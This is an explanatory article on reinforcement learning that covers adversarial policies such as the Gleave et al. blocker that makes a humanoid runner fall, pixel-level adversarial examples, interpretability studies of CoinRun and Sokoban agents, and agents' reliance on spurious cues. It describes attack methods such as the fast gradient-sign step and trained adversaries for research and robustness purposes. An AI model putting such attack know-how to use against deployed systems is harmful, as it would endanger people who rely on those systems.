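# Adversarial policies and spurious feature reliance in reinforcement learning agents

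## How an agent learns from observations and reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Agents trained this way can play Go and chess beyond human level and make simulated bodies run and wrestle, but some of them fail in situations that look easy. In one simulated contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. When the blocker drops to the ground in a contorted pose, the runner often falls over too, without being touched. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a blocker that behaves like this in *Adversarial Policies*, and it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

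That blocker had no access to the runner's software or sensors. It could only move its own body, which changed what the runner observed. To understand how that could be enough, it helps to know what an agent receives as input and how it learns from that input.

### Observations, actions and return

In the early video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down one side of the screen to bat a ball past each other. The **state** is a complete description of the game at one moment, including the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's speed and direction. The **observation** is the input the agent receives at that moment, which may omit part of the state. If the input is a single frame of the screen, it shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the agent can't tell whether the ball is approaching or moving away. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes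 two common remedies, which are to feed in the last few frames together or to use a network that carries a memory from step to step. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on key concepts, notes that authors often write *s*, for state, where the agent actually acts on the observation, *o*.

The humanoid's observation is a list of numbers rather than an image. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built the game and trained the runner in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They gave each humanoid only part of the complete state, including the angles and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's relative position and joint angles.

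At each step the agent chooses an **action**. In Pong the action is up or down, and for the humanoid it is a setting for each of 17 powered joints. The agent chooses using a rule called the **policy**, which here is a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. For example, a Pong policy might give up 70% and down 30% for a particular frame, and the agent then picks one at random with those probabilities. Learning consists of changing the network's parameters, the many adjustable numbers that determine its output for each observation.

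The environment also sends back a **reward**, a single number. In Pong it could be +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 at every other step. What the agent should maximize is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted **return**:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives a Pong agent a mild incentive to finish the point quickly. With γ = 0, only the reward at the present step would count. The discount can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the game stops after each step. Bansal and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which on that reading gives the humanoids a horizon of about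 200 steps.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over randomness in the game and in the agent's own choices. This definition doesn't specify how the policy should use the screen image. Two Pong policies that win equally often have the same expected return, even if one tracks the ball and the other relies on a different regularity.

### Trial and error

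A new Pong network has random parameters, so the paddle it controls jitters. Suppose it plays 100 points of 50 steps each and wins 20 of them. In the simplest policy gradient method, the training program adjusts the parameters so that each of the 1,000 actions from the won points becomes slightly more probable when a similar observation recurs, and each of the 4,000 actions from the lost points becomes slightly less probable. The agent then plays another 100 points with the adjusted network.

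The procedure assigns credit crudely. If the agent returned the ball well at step 10 and missed it at step 45, the procedure discourages the good return along with the miss. It also reinforces whatever the paddle does after a winning shot, even though those movements did nothing to win the point. The method still works because, over many thousands of points, good returns occur more often in points that the agent wins than in points that it loses, so they are reinforced more than they are discouraged.

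A **value estimate** helps assign credit more precisely. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward if the agent keeps following its current policy, and a network can learn to estimate it from the observation. In one standard method, which Murphy describes, the program updates the estimate for the previous state after each step, moving it a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. If the ball is about to pass the agent's paddle and the paddle cannot reach it in time, the estimate should end up near −1.

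The training program can use this estimate to check whether the result was better than expected, which is more informative than whether the agent won. Ignoring discounting, if the agent wins a point from a position with an estimated value of 0.9, the result exceeds the estimate by only 0.1, and training makes the actions that followed slightly more likely. If it wins from a position valued at −0.8, the result exceeds the estimate by 1.8, and the increase is much larger. However, the agent learns the value estimate too, and it can be badly wrong about positions unlike those it learned from.

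A humanoid that cannot yet stand will almost never win a match by moving at random, so Bansal and colleagues began with an extra reward at every step for things like staying upright and moving towards the goal. They gradually reduced this reward to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. After that, the agents learned only from the result of each match.

### Playing against oneself

Pong, like chess and Go, is a two-player **zero-sum game**, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to zero. The humanoid contests are nearly zero-sum. In most of them the winner receives a reward of +1000 and the loser −1000, but in the sumo game both players receive −1000 for a draw, so the training rewards do not always cancel. Gleave and colleagues still treat the contests as zero-sum, which seems harmless for studying who beats whom.

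An agent in such a game needs an opponent. In **self-play**, the opponent is a copy of the agent or one of its earlier versions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the approach with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. One advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the games get harder as the agent improves, without anyone having to design a series of harder exercises.

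Bansal and colleagues first paired each humanoid with the latest version of its opponent, but one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions of the opponent was more stable and produced more robust policies. Where the two roles differ, as with runner and blocker, they trained a separate policy for each, so this is self-play in a slightly loose sense. The runners and the other agents trained this way for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps.

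Training an agent against its old versions also helps prevent it from cycling through the same strategies. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so an agent that only learned to beat its latest self could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without improving overall.

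Ideally, self-play would reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by switching to another. In a zero-sum game, a policy from such a pair does no worse on average against any other opponent than it does against its partner. But self-play with neural networks is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. As Gleave and colleagues note, it may never converge, or it may converge to a point where neither player can gain from a small change in policy but one could gain from a large change. A policy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain from its falling short of equilibrium, and a long record of wins against its own past versions is weak evidence that its exploitability is low.

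### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The **training distribution** is the set of inputs an agent encounters in training and how often it encounters each one. In reinforcement learning, this distribution depends partly on the agent's own behaviour, whereas an image classifier trains on pictures collected beforehand. A Pong agent that has become good at returning serves stops seeing the positions that follow a missed serve. The opponent's behaviour has just as much influence. If the opponent in training always waits in the middle of the screen, the agent gets little experience against one that stays near the edge.

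**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs an agent receives in training and those it receives afterwards. An input unlike those in training is **out-of-distribution**. Some inputs are more unfamiliar than others, and a new level of a familiar video game is only mildly so. Designers often generate levels at random during training so that the agent has to cope with variety. A policy network has no built-in way to decline an unfamiliar input, so it outputs probabilities over actions for any list of numbers it receives.

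The blocker on the ground was probably unfamiliar to the runner, because training rewarded blockers for staying on their feet. A blocker that stopped the runner got +1000 if it was still standing at the end and 0 if it was not. Hardly any agent could stand in the first stage of training, but after that the runner would seldom have faced a blocker that lay down.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a blocker that exerted no force, and it won less than 1% of its games, so unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain why the runner fell. Something about the particular pose that the adversarial blocker learned in training mattered.

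### Inputs that someone has designed

Researchers first noticed the same contrast between an odd input and a designed one in image classifiers. In the standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixels so slightly that a human sees no difference, but the network gives the altered picture a different label. The altered picture is called an **adversarial example**.

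Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how small changes to an input can greatly change a classifier's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the attacker does the most damage by raising or lowering every input by the full ε, depending on the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then moves by ε·m·n. For a colour picture with 150,000 input values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, each change shifts the score by only 0.00007 on average, but together they shift it by 10.5. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

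Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network behaves enough like a weighted sum for the same trick to work on it. Their method finds whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

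The same altered picture often fools networks with different designs and training data. This is one reason an attacker may not need access to the network under attack, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), some 9,000 papers on the subject had not produced a satisfactory long-term defence.

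OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and compares them to "optical illusions for machines". This definition doesn't require the attacker to make only a small change to an input. Gleave and colleagues adopt this broader definition, which lets them study attackers who cannot directly modify the input.

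An attacker who edits pixels gives the agent a false observation without changing the state. Most real-world attackers can't edit what the agent observes. They can only change the state itself, and the agent then receives a true observation of the changed state. For example, a pedestrian can step into the road in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data. The blocker on the ground also changes the state. It is an **adversary**, and it follows an **adversarial policy**, which is trained to act in a shared environment in ways that make a particular agent, the **victim**, fail.

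In Pong, the adversary could only move its own paddle. Once the ball is travelling toward the agent, that paddle has no effect on where the ball will arrive, so a policy that responded only to the ball would be unaffected by the paddle's movements. But the network receives the whole screen, including the adversary's paddle, and the reward is a single number that does not single out any part of the screen. This raises the question of which parts of the screen an agent learns to respond to from reward, and how an opponent can exploit that.

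## How features form inside a trained agent

A new Pong network has random weights, so no part of it responds specifically to the ball. Training on reward can change that, because it adjusts the weights in every layer to make winning actions more probable.

### From a screen image to a change in the weights

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its **weights**, which make up most of the network's parameters, and adds up the results. In most designs, it outputs zero if the total is negative. A unit's output is called its **activation**. Networks that take images usually start with convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides over the picture and produces a map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. An early channel might respond to vertical edges, and a later one could combine several edge channels to respond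 to a paddle.

A **feature** is a property of the observation that the network computes and that can affect its action. It may occupy one channel or a weighted combination of several, which researchers call a direction in the network's activations.

The last layer produces a score for each action, which the program converts into probabilities. Many agents have one more output, for the value estimate. After each batch of games, training changes the weights according to how far the returns exceeded or fell short of the value estimates. The policy-gradient formula, which OpenAI's *Part 3* introduces in several versions, expresses this as:

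∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Âₜ ], with Âₜ = Gₜ − V(oₜ)

Here θ is the set of all the policy's weights, and J(θ) is the expected return. The gradient ∇J(θ) has one number per weight, which is how fast the expected return would rise if that weight increased slightly. The term π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) lists how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise with each weight. The advantage estimate, Âₜ, is the return Gₜ minus the value estimate V(oₜ). Its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less probable, and its size scales the change. The sum runs over the steps of a game, and E is the average over many games. The program then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights.

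The logarithm corrects for how often each action comes up. A policy that chooses up 90% of the time gets nine chances to reinforce up for every chance to reinforce down. The slope of the log probability is the slope of the probability divided by the probability, which cancels this imbalance. The division also makes the ∇ log π terms for any one observation average to zero across the actions, so subtracting the baseline V(oₜ) leaves the expected gradient unchanged and mostly reduces noise in the estimate. In the basic algorithm in Brunskill's *Lecture 6* (2026), the program refits the baseline after each batch of games by minimizing its squared error.

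In the earlier example of a Pong point won from a position valued at −0.8, the advantage is 1.8. Suppose the policy assigned the action "up" a probability of 70% and then sampled it. If training could adjust the two action scores directly, one update with a step size of 0.1 would raise that probability to about 72%.

Training changes the agent's behaviour by adjusting its network's weights. A weight in the last layer changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so a feature's connection to the action "up" grows if the feature was strongly active in that frame and stays the same if it was inactive. Backpropagation then adjusts the earlier layers so that units which pushed towards "up" respond more strongly to the same pattern next time. Over millions of steps, random filters can turn into detectors for whatever patterns accompanied results that were better or worse than expected.

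### What the reward selects

Unlike an image classifier, which is trained on labelled pictures, a Pong agent gets no labels for what is on the screen. A feature strengthens only if it helps the network choose actions or predict returns, and a simple game may need very few features. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the convolutional layers at their random starting values and trained only the layers above. The first trained layer used 1 to 3 of its 64 units in a predictable version of Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. When Norton removed the active units, the agents played no better than chance. When the convolutional layers were trained too, 55 to 64 units were active in Pong, so the low count partly reflects freezing those layers.

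Choosing actions and predicting returns may require different features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to detect whether the current part is defective, but predicting its return also requires information about how many parts remain, which depends on the level it is playing.

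Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and compared networks that share features between the policy and the value estimate with networks that use separate features for each. With the standard training method PPO, which limits how far each batch of games can shift the policy, separate policy features carried 20% less information than shared features about which training level the agent was in, while separate value features carried 35% more. Some features in a shared network may therefore be there mainly to improve the value estimate. Garcin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much worse an agent does on new levels than on its training levels, and this bound grows with the amount of information the policy's features carry about which level the agent is in.

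### Finding features in a CoinRun agent

Early studies of game-playing networks found a few recognizable features. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports edge detectors in some Atari agents, though less crisp than those in image classifiers, and a unit that responded to submarines in the game Seaquest.

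In 2020 researchers analyzed an agent trained on CoinRun much more fully. In this game, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far end, and buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava can kill the character. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for time. The agent saw a single 64 by 64 pixel image, with its speed painted into a corner, and had no memory. After about 2 billion steps of PPO, it failed on fewer than 1% of levels.

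The researchers focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where features were easiest to recognize. They first calculated how much each activation in that layer contributed to the value estimate. To do this, they raised all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and measured how sensitive the value estimate was to each one along the way. An activation's **attribution** is its average sensitivity multiplied by its actual level, and the attributions add up to the total change in the value estimate. For example, an activation of 2 with an average sensitivity of 0.01 contributes 0.02, or two percentage points of expected success.

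Next, they collected attributions from a few thousand frames and used a standard compression method to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a handful of directions. They labeled each direction by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. One did not distinguish enemies moving right from the agent. Coins generally raised the value estimate, and hazards lowered it.

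The labels also helped explain some of the network's mistakes. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall and activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, coloured grey-blue, activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

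Attribution pictures are easy to over-interpret, so the researchers tested two of their labels by editing the network. For the buzzsaw feature, they changed the next layer's weights to remove the input from that direction and leave the rest unchanged. If the label was right, the agent should have started running into buzzsaws and otherwise played as before. They edited a second copy of the network in the same way for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

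| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed | Original agent, buzzsaws invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the rates of other failures roughly unchanged, which is good evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Further rounds of editing brought the agent only about halfway to complete buzzsaw blindness before they damaged other abilities. The edit for left-moving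 enemies was less selective, since collisions with right-moving enemies went up eightfold. Enemies in CoinRun can turn round, which may explain some of that increase.

### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, and the interpretable features represented the objects that these layouts rearrange. The researchers suspected a connection and proposed the **diversity hypothesis**, which holds that varied training usually produces interpretable features and that such features seldom appear without it. The kind of feature depends on what varies, so varied layouts should lead to interpretable features for objects but not necessarily for small patterns of colour. An agent that replays the same few levels can memorize them and gains little from a general buzzsaw detector, but memorized details are of little use on levels it has never seen.

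To test how the number of training levels affects a network's features, researchers trained pairs of networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. All the networks finished more than 99% of their own training levels. On new levels, the networks trained on 100 levels finished 63%, and on average 20% of their features were judged interpretable. With 10,000 training levels the figures were 97% and 68%, and with 100,000 they were 99% and 84%. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps remained. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

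The trend is large, but the measurements are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from the shape of the value curve, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Interpretability didn't improve between 100 and 1,000 levels, although performance on new levels rose from 63% to 74%. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. When they added variety to the game's graphics, they also tried visualizing features by generating images to activate chosen units, but still got only clouds of colour.

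Later work on Procgen gives some indirect support to the idea that varied levels lead to features people can recognize. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, grouped the situations that an agent's network represents similarly, and 15 human raters mostly agreed that the groups made sense. However, the researchers had trained the network with an added clustering module that pulled similar situations closer together. A standard PPO agent showed no such clear groups in their plots.

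### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the CoinRun analysis, people had to look at activations and guess what they stood for. Another approach is to choose a property in advance and check whether it can be read from the network. A **linear probe** does this by predicting the property from a weighted sum of activations, without changing the network. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied linear probes to two networks that had learned to simulate Pong, and the probes accounted for 97% and 98% of the variation in the ball's position. Unlike an agent trained only on reward, these networks had to predict the game's next frames, so they needed to represent the ball whether or not it mattered for reward.

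Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent had learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance, but its network had a memory that it updated three times before every move. This memory held 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers.

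Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the square's raw observation, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when a path turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

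Researchers can also use a probe to intervene, because its weights define a vector for each answer. Adding the vector for "never" to the numbers for a square should push the network towards a plan that avoids that square. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the "never" vector to squares along the short route and the vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

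Interventions on the agent's own route worked in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, against 28% to 34% with random vectors. Interventions on the route of a box worked in 56% to 81%, against 4% to 32%. A crude disturbance can therefore sometimes send the agent the long way too, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on its representations of these routes. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the number of extra puzzles the agent could solve when it had time to wait.

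Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, studied a similar network in more detail. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside it that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to 59 channels, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

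AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, without their results or access to the web. On average, the team recovered 8.3 of 11 findings. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data, but other research systems built on the same or similar models recovered at most 19% of the findings. The team was better at finding information in the network with probes than at showing through interventions how the network used it.

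### What a readable feature leaves open

Suppose a Pong opponent follows the ball, so that its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. A probe trained to predict the ball's height could then succeed by reading an activation that responds only to the paddle. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns, a probe can be accurate even if the network does not use the information. In the Sokoban work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next action, they succeeded in 20.7% of cases using the probe for agent movement and in 53.2% using the channels they had identified directly.

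Interventions are better evidence that an agent uses a feature, if they are selective. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the targeted information without broadly corrupting the rest. The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun came close to that standard.

Even a selective edit doesn't show why an agent relies on a feature. The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 reward for every step, which favors short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of route length in the channels that hold its plan. The network extends all its candidate routes at the same rate, and the shorter one usually wins because it connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

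The same problem affects the coin feature in CoinRun, where every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The 2020 researchers pointed out that a network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, with much the same effect. It could also add two points for the wall and ignore the coin. All three give the same estimate on the training levels, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The difference would show only if someone separated the coin from the wall. When later experimenters moved the coin, their agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

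## Why reward may not separate a cause from a correlate

In CoinRun's training levels, an agent earned exactly the same reward whether it went for the coin or for the end of the level. A toy example with two inputs can show what training does in such a case.

### Two cues and one reward

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and receives a reward of 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the wrong one. The true cue, x, is +1 when right is correct and −1 when left is correct. A second cue, z, equals x at every step of training but has no influence on the reward. The agent observes (x, 2z), with z doubled perhaps because it comes from a larger or brighter object.

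The policy is a weighted sum of the two inputs, with both weights starting at zero:

m = w₁·x + w₂·2z

The agent chooses the correct action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin by which it prefers that action. At first m is zero, so the agent guesses.

If p is the probability of the correct choice, the expected reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of w₁. The rate for w₂ is 2p(1 − p) because its input is twice as large. At the first update, where p is one half, these rates are 0.25 and 0.5. Both shrink as the agent improves, but their ratio stays the same, so w₂ stays exactly twice as large as w₁. Because the input from z is also twice as large as the input from x, z contributes four times as much to the margin as x, or four fifths of the total.

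When the margin reaches 5, the weights are 1 and 2 and the agent is right 99.3% of the time. If someone reverses z so that it always equals −x, the margin becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the agent is right less than 5% of the time. Further training makes the problem worse. At a margin of 10, the agent is almost never wrong in training, but with z reversed it is right only 0.25% of the time.

Other weights would have earned the same reward in training:

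| w₁ | w₂ | Correct in training | Correct with z reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The reward does not favor the first row. Training arrives at the second because of the scale of the inputs and the starting weights, which are unrelated to what causes reward. If x and z sometimes disagreed, the reward could differ between the rows, though rare disagreements may not be enough, as a later section discusses. Real networks are not linear and their weights don't start at zero, so the four-fifths figure won't carry over to them, but the same kind of tie occurs.

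### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a correlation like this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained an agent on 47 levels and rewarded it for moving forward. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background. None of these helps Sonic move, but the timer advances as the agent gets further into a level, and the background slides backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

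The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training on the full picture. They also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard probably did some harm, but covering it brought only a modest gain. The clouds were still visible, and new levels are hard for other reasons too.

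Song and colleagues call this failure **observational overfitting**, and describe it by splitting the observation into two parts:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the parts of the picture that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the enemies. g_θ produces the parts that vary by level, such as the scenery, and h combines the two into one observation. A policy that uses only f does equally well whatever the scenery. But in a single level, g_θ may contain enough information to act on, and the reward doesn't penalize the agent for using it.

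Song and colleagues showed that in a simple linear control problem with one training level, many policies do equally well and differ only in how much they rely on each part of the observation. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the reliance on g_θ, the irrelevant part, so the policy must do worse on new levels. In experiments on the multi-step problem, the loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

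How much an agent memorizes also depends on the network's design. When the researchers showed agents only the g_θ part, which makes it impossible to learn anything general, a small convolutional network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network with more parameters could not memorize even two, so a larger network is not always more prone to this kind of overfitting.

### Correlations that the agent's habits create

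Sonic's timer reliably indicates the agent's position only while the agent plays in its usual way. If the agent stopped for ten seconds, the same clock time would correspond to a different place in the level. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this problem **policy confounding** in *Bad Habits*. The agent's own policy creates a correlation between parts of its experience that disappears when the agent leaves its usual paths.

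Their main example is a small maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it gets +1 for reaching the goal of that colour and −1 for reaching the other. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, which favours shorter routes. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only once and has to remember it.

An agent that wanders at random needs to remember the signal, because it could be anywhere in the maze after seeing either colour. But once it has learned a short route to each goal, it goes up at the start for green and down for purple. From the second step on, its location is enough to work out which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and keep following its current path without losing any reward.

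The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that still remembered the signal could correct its course, but the trained agents often followed the new path to the wrong goal. Their returns on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled into fixed routes.

To test whether the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped the remembered colour for the other one and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect at the upper right of the maze. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the signal had become more important at the start of the route. The agents had therefore learned to use the true cause late in the route and then stopped using it there. The test measured only the network's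 output, so some trace of the signal may have remained inside the network.

The formal definition of policy confounding relies on the difference between observing something and making it happen. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with sailors and scurvy. The health of sailors who happen to eat fruit may differ from the health that all sailors would have if someone required them to eat it, because the fruit-eaters may differ from the others in further ways. Researchers write "do" for the second case. Let Φ(s) be the information about the state that the agent's network keeps. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

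R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch affects predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the agent actually visits. The right side covers every state with the same value of Φ, including those that the agent never reaches by itself. If the maze agent keeps only its location, then at the green goal the left side is +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. The right side could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

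An agent that learns by acting can still confuse correlation with cause, because it experiments only with its actions. Deng and colleagues note that such an agent can sometimes estimate the effects of its actions directly. It can try going left instead of right, but it can't put itself on the upper path with a purple signal in memory unless its policy sometimes takes it there.

This is why experience from outside the usual routes helps. The agents that failed on the ice used PPO, which learns only from recent games. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, coped well with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. It did worse when the store held only the latest 10,000 steps, because these no longer included the wandering of early training. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline.

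Random actions were not enough in another of the paper's tasks, Key2Door, in which the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Suau (2025) explains in *Breaking Habits* why the agent can so easily learn to ignore the key. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door, and an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the time. In the test, the agent starts next to the door without the key, and an agent that relies on location walks straight to the door.

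Suau also found that training on the advantage, the return minus the value estimate, can reduce the problem. Suppose the estimate depends on the agent's location but not on whether it has the key. For the agent that acts well 90% of the time, the estimate for walking to the door is 0.994. Walking there with the key therefore has an advantage of only 0.006, while walking there without it has an advantage of −0.994, so one such mistake counts for more than 100 successes. With raw returns, each success would count as 1 and each mistake as 0, and the agent would learn almost nothing from its mistakes.

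In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well when forced off their usual routes, while agents trained on raw returns did badly. However, most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in every batch, and in Key2Door this rescaling removed the benefit. Suau suggests that the rescaling also explains the earlier PPO failures. He draws no conclusion about more complex environments. Using advantages also can't help with a mistake the agent never makes in training.

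### Too much detail or too little

The maze agent failed because it stopped using information it needed, but an agent can also fail by using too much information. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to tell these failures apart. They divide the network into a recognition part, ρ, which turns the image into features, and a decision part, π, which turns the features into actions.

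An agent's regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return. Writing V(ρ, π) for the return of a given pair, and ρ₀ and π₀ for the agent's own parts, they split the regret in two:

recognition regret = max V(ρ, π) − max V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

The first maximum ranges over both parts of the network, and the others only over the decision part. **Recognition regret** is therefore the return that no decision part could obtain from these features. **Decision regret** is the return that a better decision part could obtain from them.

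In the researchers' worked example, the best possible return is 4.263. If the recognition part guesses at random 10% of the time, the return with the best decision part is 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision part also acts at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

The split is most useful for an agent that did well in training but failed in a new environment. The researchers retrain only the decision part there, and the improvement is the decision regret. They then compare the retrained agent with one trained there from scratch, and any remaining gap is the recognition regret. If most of the regret comes from decisions, they call the features **over-specific**, meaning that the network kept irrelevant detail along with what it needed. If most comes from recognition, they call the features **under-specific**, meaning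 that they lack something necessary.

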